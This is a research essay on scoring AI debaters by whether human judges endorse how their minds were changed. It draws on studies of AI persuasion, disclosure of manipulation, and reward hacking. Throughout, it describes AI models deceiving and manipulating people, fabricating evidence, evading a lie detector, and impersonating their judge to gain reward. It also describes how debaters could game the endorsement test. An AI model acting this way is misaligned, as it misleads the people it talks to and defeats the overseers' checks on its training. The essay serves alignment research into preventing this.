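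Much of this fall was probably ordinary persuasion. The rebuttal followed the notice with no rating in between, so the effect of the notice alone is unknown. People who had just read that the AI lied to them may also have guessed which way the researchers expected their rating to go. Some of the false belief may have survived, since people ended about 6 points below their starting point after the correction, while those who heard only the case against their theory ended 12 points below theirs. This comparison is loose because the models in the two conversations had different instructions.

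A second model could do less in a moral debate. It could point out that thoughtful people disagree about what children owe their parents, but rebutting the claim itself would require taking a side, which would make the model a third debater.

Correcting false statements also does little about true ones that mislead. In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, but it still raised belief by 4.8 points on average, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. To undo this influence, someone has to supply what the persuader left out, such as the surveys of parents who would rather pay for help.

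### Disclosure before the conversation

People who know about an influence in advance can argue with it as they listen. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among participants who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The similarity is unsurprising, since at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points among the remaining participants, who saw the same label along with the chatbot's aim and a quotation of its instructions.

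These participants also rated the conversation as more manipulative, mentally argued back more, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign. They were barely angrier than the other participants.

The result is awkward for the endorsement test because the chatbot was instructed to argue from evidence. Participants may have objected to the concealment rather than the arguments, but the experiment does not show which, because the card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together. An explanation that mentions how a debater earns its reward could have the same effect, in which case even a debater with good evidence would lose credit.

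### Disclosure during the conversation

DISARM, an interface built by Smith and colleagues, labels manipulation as it happens. Participants rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", then picked a related question to ask an AI adviser. The adviser tried to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing its agenda. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

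People in both groups saw an ordinary chat for the first three replies. One group then saw a notice saying that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a tactic. A person who opened the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics and aims so far. An earlier version showed all of this in a permanent side panel, but the 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it. This finding is useful for anyone writing explanations for judges.

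The adviser supplied the labels itself, because before each reply it had to choose at most one of 17 tactics and one of five hidden aims, which the interface then displayed. Smith and colleagues had first tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than expected by chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. An endorsement test could not count on labels as good as the adviser's, because a debater rewarded for approval would have a reason to disguise its plan.

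On average, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them. Results varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 25 and 23 points. Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their ratings, so the disclosures did not simply leave people unsure what to think.

The second and last belief rating came before the debrief, so the study does not show whether people who learned the adviser's aim only afterwards would have returned to their earlier view. This weakens what looks like strong support for the endorsement test. It is also unclear how far the other group had moved during the three replies before the first notice. The labels reversed part of the change if that group had already moved several points by then, and otherwise only prevented it.

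The debrief did change what people thought of the advice. They rated it from 1 to 7 before and after learning that the adviser had used manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim.

| Rating of the advice | No disclosures, before → after debrief | Disclosures, before → after debrief |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
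| Helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

On every item, people who had seen no disclosures rated the advice higher after learning the truth than people who had seen disclosures rated it before their debrief. Disclosure may be weaker when it comes late, or one general statement at the end may be weaker than repeated labels on the replies. Among people who had seen no disclosures, intention to act on the advice also fell by less than opinion of its accuracy. Some of them presumably still found it useful, much as the book buyers still wanted their books.

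### Why the results differ

| What people learned from | When | What it revealed | Where they had expressed a view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or debrief about autocomplete | Before or after writing | A bias | In their own essay | Shift unchanged |
| Debrief about sponsored books | After choosing | Which books were sponsored, and the aim | In a choice | About one keeper in seven gave up the book |
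| Notice and rebuttal about a conspiracy theory | After the conversation | The deception and each false claim | In a chat | Belief fell below its starting point |
| Card about a policy chatbot | Before the conversation | Aim, method and concealment | In a chat | Half the shift |
| DISARM | From the third reply on | Tactics and aims | In a chat | About a fifth of the shift |

Timing cannot explain all of these results. Of the five studies, only the autocomplete study compared the same kind of message before and after, and neither version worked. The conspiracy correction came late and still worked very well. Timing probably matters when the person can answer back. People who saw DISARM's labels disputed what the adviser said in 28% of their messages, about six times as often as they challenged its motives. A judge who reads an explanation after the debate can still think of objections, but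 has to remember the passage and go back over it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide better evidence that the content of the disclosure matters, because they varied only that. People already knew what the AI label disclosed, but not the chatbot's aim and instructions. Similarly, when Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers in advance and marked the promoted books "Sponsored", the share choosing one fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The label identified the paid promotions but did not reveal that the model was describing the alternatives in flat or discouraging terms.

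This makes the results hard to apply to debate, because judges know from the start that each debater wants to win. Telling them so again would probably do as little as telling people that a chatbot is an AI. An explanation can add the method and its measured effect, for instance that similar people moved 10 points less without the passage about the mother. None of these experiments disclosed a method to people who already knew the aim, so the drop from 12.6 points to 6.3 is weak evidence of how judges would respond.

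Putting a view into one's own words may make it harder to change. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which people with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and also more likely to say they held that opinion. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed some people the same kind of arguments as a plain list before they wrote, and the list had less effect than the autocomplete. They do not claim to know why, but people may adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or find those arguments easier to recall. Learning that the tool was biased would not remove any of these causes, because the essay is still the person's own.

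This account is plausible, but it relies on comparing different studies, and the choice blindness experiments gave only weak evidence that defending an opinion makes it last. It would still be easy to allow for by having judges give only a number straight after the debate and write their reasons after reading the explanation.

An experiment on a single debate could separate the causes. Researchers would randomly assign judges to an explanation that mentions only the debater's wish to win or one that describes the tactic and its average effect. Half of each group would write a justification first. Another group would read unrelated text and then rate the claim again, because ratings can drift back without any explanation. Costello and colleagues had no such group for their correction, so some of the fall they measured may have been drift.

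### Approval and later regret

None of these experiments followed people for long after the disclosure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average.

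Some people did express regret, mainly about their actions. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many soon wrote things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people had adopted and acted on false beliefs that the AI confirmed, such as belief in elaborate conspiracies against them, and most of them kept those beliefs.

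A likely reason for the difference is that a bad message gets a bad reply, while someone who believes in a false conspiracy can fit almost any event into that belief. If so, a mistaken moral opinion is like the conspiracy belief, because nothing that later happens to the judge will show that grown children do not owe their parents care.

The ratings and the regrets come from different conversations, so the study does not show the same people approving and then regretting. Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only when someone expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed much of it. Researchers running an endorsement test could do better by asking a sample of judges the endorsement question again after a few weeks.

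### Three outcomes and how to score them

Explaining the influence to the judge can weaken their belief, lower their trust in the debater, or lead them to disapprove of the influence without changing their belief. These outcomes can occur together, but they need to be treated differently.

Suppose the judge's belief drops from 70 to 60 after reading about the guilt. As Lena's case showed, this drop should not decide the reward. The size of a drop is also a poor measure of how bad the influence was, since the conspiracy correction took people past their starting point.

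A judge who learns about the guilt may think worse of everything that debater said, including the passage about inconsistent views. In the DISARM study, learning about one manipulative adviser made people in both groups less inclined to think that AI assistants in general are honest about their aims. Judges who sit through many debates could come to refuse everything. People do seem to make some distinctions, because the disclosures lowered ratings of how capable the adviser was much less than ratings of how ethical it was. Researchers can check for spillover by having half the judges assess the inconsistency passage before they read about the guilt, and the other half afterwards. If the second half endorse it much less often, researchers should always ask about that passage first, or ask different judges about each passage.

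The judge may read the explanation, say that no debater should do this to them again, and still rate the claim at 70. The test should score this as a refusal. The debater should get no credit for the part of the change that the passage produced, even though it has lasted.

The alternative would be to treat a belief that survives disclosure as one the judge has accepted. Training would then favour the kinds of influence that are hardest to undo. A debater that worked like the biased autocomplete would do very well, because the autocomplete's effect survived both the warning and the debrief. The experiments with invented scores and invented firefighters also show that people can keep a belief after its support has been discredited, so a belief's survival is weak evidence that people approve of how they acquired it.

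In the invented removal experiment, people who read the debate without the guilt passage moved 10 points less on average. Suppose a judge who moved 30 points, to 70, refuses to endorse that passage and drops to 66. If the passage moved this judge by the average 10 points, 6 of the remaining 26 points still come from the guilt, so a designer shouldn't count all 26 as having withstood scrutiny. The other 20 should count only if the judge endorses the rest of the speech.

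Nobody knows how often judges would disapprove of an influence and keep the belief. *The Hidden Puppet Master* describes a study in which participants were told the AI's hidden incentive and then asked whether it was morally wrong. That question is only about the AI's aim, and a judge could think the aim harmless but the method unfair. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did ask about methods. On average, people who knew the chatbot's instructions disapproved more but still moved 6.3 points towards its side. These averages don't show whether the people who disapproved were the ones who moved.

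Judges who disapprove of how their minds were changed but stay at 70 may want help. Researchers can offer them the opponent's best reply and remind them that impressions often outlast their causes. This help is also persuasion, so researchers have to wait until the judges' answers to the endorsement question are recorded. They should not aim to bring everyone back to 40, because 40 was only where the judges happened to start.

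## Turning the judge's answer into a reward

A judge answers the endorsement question with yes or no, but training requires a numerical reward. A scoring rule for converting the answer into a reward works if it rewards honest argument more than manipulation over many debates, even if it gets some of them wrong.

### Expected reward

The simplest rule gives a debater one point if the judge's mind changes in its favour and the judge endorses the change, and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be the chance that a way of arguing changes the judge's mind, and *e* the endorsement rate, the share of those changes that judges endorse. The debater's expected reward is *p* × *e*, so the rule favours honest argument over manipulation only if honest argument has the higher *p* × *e*.

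Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest argument changes the judge's mind in 50% of debates and judges endorse 80% of those changes. Honest argument then earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 points per debate. Manipulation changes the judge's mind in 70% of debates, but judges endorse only 40% of those changes, so it earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A reward for belief change alone would have favoured manipulation, giving it 0.70 points per debate and honest argument 0.50.

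Manipulation earns 0.7 × *e*, which is more than honest argument's 0.40 once *e*, the share of manipulated changes that judges endorse, exceeds 0.40 / 0.7, or about 57%. So the rule can fail even when judges endorse honest argument much more often than manipulation. This threshold falls as manipulation gets more effective. If manipulation changed 90% of minds, the threshold would be 44%.

### A penalty for rejected changes

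Designers could also subtract a point for each change that the judge rejects. The expected reward is then *p* × *e* − *p* × (1 − *e*), or *p* × (2*e* − 1). Honest argument now averages 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 points per debate, and manipulation averages 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14. The two would be equal if manipulation's 2*e* − 1 were 0.30 / 0.7, so the flip point rises to about 71%.

| Rule | Honest argument | Manipulation | Manipulation pays better if judges endorse |
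|---|---|---|---|
| Any change counts | 0.50 | 0.70 | Any share |
| Only endorsed changes count | 0.40 | 0.28 | More than 57% |
| Rejected changes also cost a point | 0.30 | −0.14 | More than 71% |

The penalty may lead debaters to avoid sound arguments that people dislike hearing. Suppose a debater points out that the judge accepted years of free childcare from their mother and now says that such help creates no debts. This argument is true and relevant, and it changes the minds of half the judges who hear it, but only 45% of those judges endorse it because it is uncomfortable to hear. Without the penalty, it earns about 0.23. A platitude about the importance of family changes the minds of one judge in ten, 90% of whom endorse it, and earns 0.09. With the penalty, the platitude earns 0.08 and the uncomfortable argument loses 0.05, so the debater would do better to say nothing than to mention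 the childcare. Moral arguments often criticise the listener, so this could happen a lot.

Larger penalties make this worse and add little protection. If a rejected change loses two points, the flip point rises only to 76%, but an argument earns a reward only if more than two-thirds of the people it persuades endorse the change. If a rejected change loses four points, even the honest argument in the example earns nothing.

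### Measuring endorsement rates with planted tactics

Nobody knows the real endorsement rates. To estimate them, designers could secretly instruct a debater to use a particular tactic in some debates and only plain argument in others, then compare how often judges endorse how their minds were changed.

The planting has a precedent. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) told models to use only one of 42 persuasion strategies throughout a conversation, and had another model check which strategies appeared. They wanted to know which strategies persuade a listener, not which ones people approve of. Their list also shows that someone has to decide which tactics count as manipulation, since it puts anchoring, the bias behind the number 90, among the 31 acceptable strategies.

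Designers need to measure persuasion and approval separately. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave people an AI adviser that was helpful, unhelpful or mixed. When asked how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the helpful one 3.0 on average, the mixed one 4.6 and the unhelpful one 5.6. Yet the unhelpful adviser persuaded people 61% of the time on the final trial.

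The samples don't need to be huge. If a planted guilt trip changes 100 judges' minds and 40 of them endorse the change, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the endorsement rate is safely below 57%. Distinguishing a true rate of 50% from 57% would take about 200 changed minds, or nearly 300 debates if the tactic changes the judge's mind 70% of the time.

The estimates should include the answers that judges give when asked again a few weeks later. In the closest experiment on delayed approval, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping advice. They trained one chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after its advice, and another on ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the screen they needed. When tested on 200 people, the two chatbots got almost the same rating at first, 3.74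 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

The method works because the chatbot's words cannot change the outcome that the customer sees. Similarly, the debater must not be able to shape the explanation of how the judge was influenced. But the comparison makes the endorsement test look better than it is, because a moral debate has no such outcome to reveal.

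The explanation's wording also adds uncertainty. If the endorsement rate for the guilt trip varies from 35% to 65% depending on the wording, the range includes the flip point, so we can't tell whether the rule favours honest argument.

### What one endorsement tells you

Even when the endorsement rates are known, the probability that a judge who answers yes was manipulated depends on how common manipulation is. The table applies the rates from the first example to 1,000 debates.

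| Share of debates that are manipulative | Endorsed changes from honest argument | Endorsed changes from manipulation | Manipulated share of endorsed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 28 | 7% |
| 50% | 200 | 140 | 41% |
| 90% | 40 | 252 | 86% |

The reward favours honest argument in every row, because an honest debate earns 0.40 on average and a manipulative one 0.28. But if someone collected the endorsed changes of mind as examples of good persuasion, most would come from honest argument in the first row and from manipulation in the last.

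### Training finds the exceptions

An average endorsement rate can also hide a tactic that gets more reward than honest argument. Suppose three manipulative tactics each change 70% of minds, and judges endorse the changes 20%, 30% and 70% of the time. The average is 40%, well below the flip point, but the third tactic gets a reward of 0.49, which is more than honest argument gets. Training would move towards that tactic and drop the other two. The endorsement rate therefore has to stay below the flip point for every tactic, including those that nobody thought to plant.

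An experiment with lie detectors suggests how far a model may exploit the mistakes of the judge that rewards it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small language models with a reward of 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie that the detector caught and 2 for a lie that it missed. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3*d*, so honesty should bring a higher reward when the detector catches more than a third of them. But when it caught less than about 70 to 75%, models that learned from their own attempts learned to write the kind of lie that it missed, and ended up lying in over 85% of their answers.

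Models that learned from a fixed set of example answers, and so couldn't try new lies, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped. When that penalty was very weak, the answers became formulaic, beginning with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", and got past the detector.

Judges who refuse to endorse 60% of manipulated changes of mind are loosely comparable to a detector that catches 60% of lies, though people vary more than a fixed detector and the rewards differ. Still, a designer who measured 40% endorsement before training and considered that safely below 57% would be too optimistic.

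### What models have learned from judges

For a while, the best-known evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead people was an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training on people's ratings. After this training, the rate at which hurried human evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about stories and 18.3% on programming tasks.

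That result is now doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model had not seen the stories. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this and other problems in one setting and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. Moral debates normally have a similar problem, because they have no answer key.

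Better evidence comes from models trained to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made their claims less accurate. Wei and colleagues trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials and rewarded them for moving a juror played by a model towards conviction. When the juror started out sceptical, invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six.

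Telling a model to be honest does little if the reward favours something else. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated voters and told them to stay truthful. One model gained almost five percentage points in head-to-head contests with its untrained version, while the share of its campaign messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Misbehaviour increased in nine of their ten comparisons.

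Google DeepMind's experiment on mathematics problems shows most clearly what a second debater adds. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained alone against a weaker model judge soon learned to exploit the judge. The scores the judge gave went up while the share of correct answers went down. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

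Adding a critic that earned points when the judge rejected the solution prevented most of this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the model trained alone and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which may matter more for moral debates, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

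The critic learned bad habits. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations. It won almost every time when its criticisms had no length limit, so the researchers capped them at between 50 and 150 words. Some of this is tolerable because the researchers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. In a moral debate, both debaters speak to the judge, so people would hear the critic's bad habits too.

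### How debaters could exploit the endorsement test

Debaters could learn a style that judges approve of regardless of the argument's merits. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, and the model itself judged which arguments were better. Its answers became more decisive, with many more uses of "must" and "should". Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous moral questions in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But it went along with the user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

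Each version of the training was run only once, and no human judged the model's arguments, but people may also mistake a firm tone for a good reason. Designers can test this by giving judges the same argument in a firm tone and a tentative one. If judges endorse the firm version much more often, the explanation of how their minds were changed should mention the tone.

A debater might also choose tactics that sound harmless when described. Even if it didn't write the explanation, it could learn that judges accept "the debater told a story about a lonely man" more readily than "the debater made you feel guilty", and put its guilt trips into stories. Asking the debater what it was doing may not help, because it could give an innocent account without knowing that it was wrong. During training, Wei and colleagues' models got worse at recognising that their own inventions were false.

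Some debaters would aim their speeches at the endorsement question itself. One example is the sentence telling Vera that her guilt was her conscience recognising a debt. A cruder debater could say, "You will be asked whether this was fair, and honest people admit when they needed to hear something." DeepMind's solver did something similar when it wrote "The judge is convinced" into its solutions. Designers could ban any mention of the question, but they would have trouble banning the sentence about Vera's guilt, because it is also a claim about morality. To catch it, they would need a second opinion from people who have not heard the debate.

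Finally, a debater could gain by falsely accusing an honest opponent of manipulation, since in a zero-sum game whatever one side loses the other gains. Suppose false accusations lower the endorsement rate for honest argument from 80% to 55%. Under the simple rule, the honest debater's expected reward falls from 0.40 to 0.275. With a one-point penalty, it falls from 0.30 to 0.05, so the penalty doubles the accuser's gain.

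In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic loses if it disputes a computer program that the judge then finds correct. An endorsement test could make accusations riskier in the same way, by taking a point from a debater that calls a passage manipulative if the judge still endorses the passage. If a successful accusation also gains one point, a debater benefits on average from accusing only when the accusation is more than 50% likely to succeed. This deters wild accusations but not skilful ones, which need checking against removal experiments.

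The accused should also be able to reply. With the weakened judge in DeepMind's experiment, letting the solver answer the critic nearly restored the accuracy that the standard judge had achieved without a reply. The solver's replies consisted partly of capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

### When no change is recorded

All these rules start from a change in the judge's rating, but a debater can also manipulate someone into keeping a belief. Suppose a judge whose rating is 40 is close to accepting that grown children owe their parents care, and the debater arguing against this frightens her with a made-up story about a daughter who went bankrupt caring for her father. Her rating stays at 40, so nobody asks whether she endorses anything, and the debater who frightened her has kept its opponent from scoring.

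A removal experiment can detect this. If similar people move to 60 on average without the story, the story held the judge's rating down by about 20 points. That would count as influence, and she could say whether she endorses it. In debates without such an experiment, designers could ask judges whether anything made it harder to change their minds.

A judge who already knows the good arguments on both sides may also be right not to change their mind, in which case two honest debaters earn nothing. Under the simple rule, any manipulation that works and that judges sometimes endorse then earns more than honest argument. A one-point penalty removes this advantage unless judges endorse more than half of the manipulated changes. This is the best argument for a penalty, even though it also discourages uncomfortable arguments.

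Debaters may also behave worse with judges who hold firm opinions. Wei and colleagues found that, after training, false information appeared in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical one. A debater has few honest ways to earn a reward from a judge whose opinion is well founded.

Judges who refuse endorsement out of pride cause the opposite error. Suppose a reliable doctor's testimony changes 60% of judges' minds, and 80% of those judges would endorse the change if they didn't mind relying on someone else's word. The testimony would then earn 0.48, more than the plain argument in the first example. If pride lowers the endorsement rate to 50%, the testimony earns 0.30, or nothing if there is a penalty.

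Designers can measure this by planting expert testimony they know to be reliable. If outsiders endorse it 80% of the time but judges who relied on it endorse it only 50% of the time, the reward for such testimony could use the outsiders' rate. Debaters would then have a reason to present ordinary claims as expert testimony, so someone would have to check that each expert exists and said what the debater reports.

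### Honest opinion or good argument

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has asked whether the judge of a debate should give an honest opinion on the question or reward good arguing. A judge who gives an honest opinion doesn't reward a good argument that leaves that opinion unchanged. They also won't rule for one side just because it caught the other in a lie, since the lie may be weak evidence of which answer is right. Debaters that are still learning therefore get little credit for improving.

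Rewarding good arguing requires rules about what counts as good, and debaters can easily abuse simple rules. If every unanswered statement counts as true, debaters will compete for the last word. If the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, the safest strategy is to state an answer without making any supporting claims that an opponent could attack.

In an endorsement test, judges already give their opinion in the rating and their view of how the debater argued in the endorsement question. A judge who believes 60 but writes 30 to punish a lie makes the measured change in belief meaningless. They can instead write 60 and punish the lie by refusing to endorse how the debater argued.

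This doesn't fully answer Demski, because *p* × *e* still gives no reward for a good argument that changes nobody's mind. Designers could add a small bonus, such as a tenth of a point, when a judge calls a passage a good reason but keeps their rating. A large bonus would be a mistake because it would reward approval alone and could produce the confident style that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found.

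On factual questions, some researchers have firmly chosen to ask judges for their honest opinion. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about early debate experiments, Samuel Bowman said judges should stay at 50–50 even if one debater argued much better, unless that debater had made a complete case. The judges practised for months on questions with known answers and reached about 84% accuracy, but they were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7% of questions. Bowman worried that people may have blind spots that no amount of practice removes.

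Judges in an endorsement test could practise on examples with manipulative tactics planted in them. This would probably help them spot made-up statistics, which anyone would consider wrong. But the feedback would also partly teach them the designers' view of which appeals to guilt are fair.

### Reward, veto or audit

Using endorsement directly as a reward gives it the most influence over what debaters learn, but also gives debaters the most reason to exploit it. Training this way requires more answers than people can realistically supply, so designers would have to train a model to predict what judges endorse. Wu's experiment with reversed labels suggests that mistakes in close cases, which are common in moral debates, could badly damage such a model.

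A veto cancels a reward that the debater would otherwise have earned. Vetoing each belief change separately is equivalent to the *p* × *e* rule. Designers could instead veto whole kinds of tactic, which is a different method. They could measure endorsement with planted tactics, forbid any tactic that judges endorse less than 70% of the time, and let debaters earn the full reward for the rest. Debaters would then have less reason to seek approval above 70%, because it earns nothing extra.

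The veto handles borderline cases badly. It would give full credit to a manipulative tactic that judges endorse 71% of the time, and that tactic would beat honest argument if it changed more minds. It would forbid the doctor's testimony, which judges endorse 50% of the time. A new tactic would have no measured endorsement rate. Human and model readers also often disagree about which tactic a passage uses.

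Still, penalties for listed tactics have had some success. In Wei and colleagues' trials, combining such penalties with advice on acceptable strategies and a few clean examples best balanced persuasion and good conduct. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. Invented claims were easy to spot in these trials because there was a fixed list of evidence, which a moral debate lacks.

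In an audit, endorsement has no effect on the reward. Designers train the debaters in some other way, then run a sample of debates with human judges to see what the judges endorse. Because the debaters are never rewarded for endorsement, they have no chance to learn what produces it. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers suggest that strong training against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something is added to prevent this. They see people setting the rules of debate and auditing the results, while AI judges supply the reward. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping some monitoring out of training. Many of the lies that got past their detector still scored as more suspicious than true answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

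An audit can also use checks that are too slow for training, such as questions asked later, outside opinions and the well-informed conditions that Tarsney proposes.

But an audit doesn't train the debaters, so they still need a reward. If that reward is belief change alone, the audit will mostly record manipulation. A more sensible plan would combine an opponent, limits on length, and penalties for checkable false claims, and at first use endorsement only as an audit. Designers could then add endorsement to the reward for tactics whose measured rates are far from the flip point, while reserving some judges and question wordings for the audit.

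Even then, the audit can become a reward by accident. If a company trains ten debaters and releases the one judges endorse most, it has selected for endorsement, though much more weakly than training would. A final check with new judges and newly planted tactics would show whether the chosen debater argues better or was just lucky with the first group.
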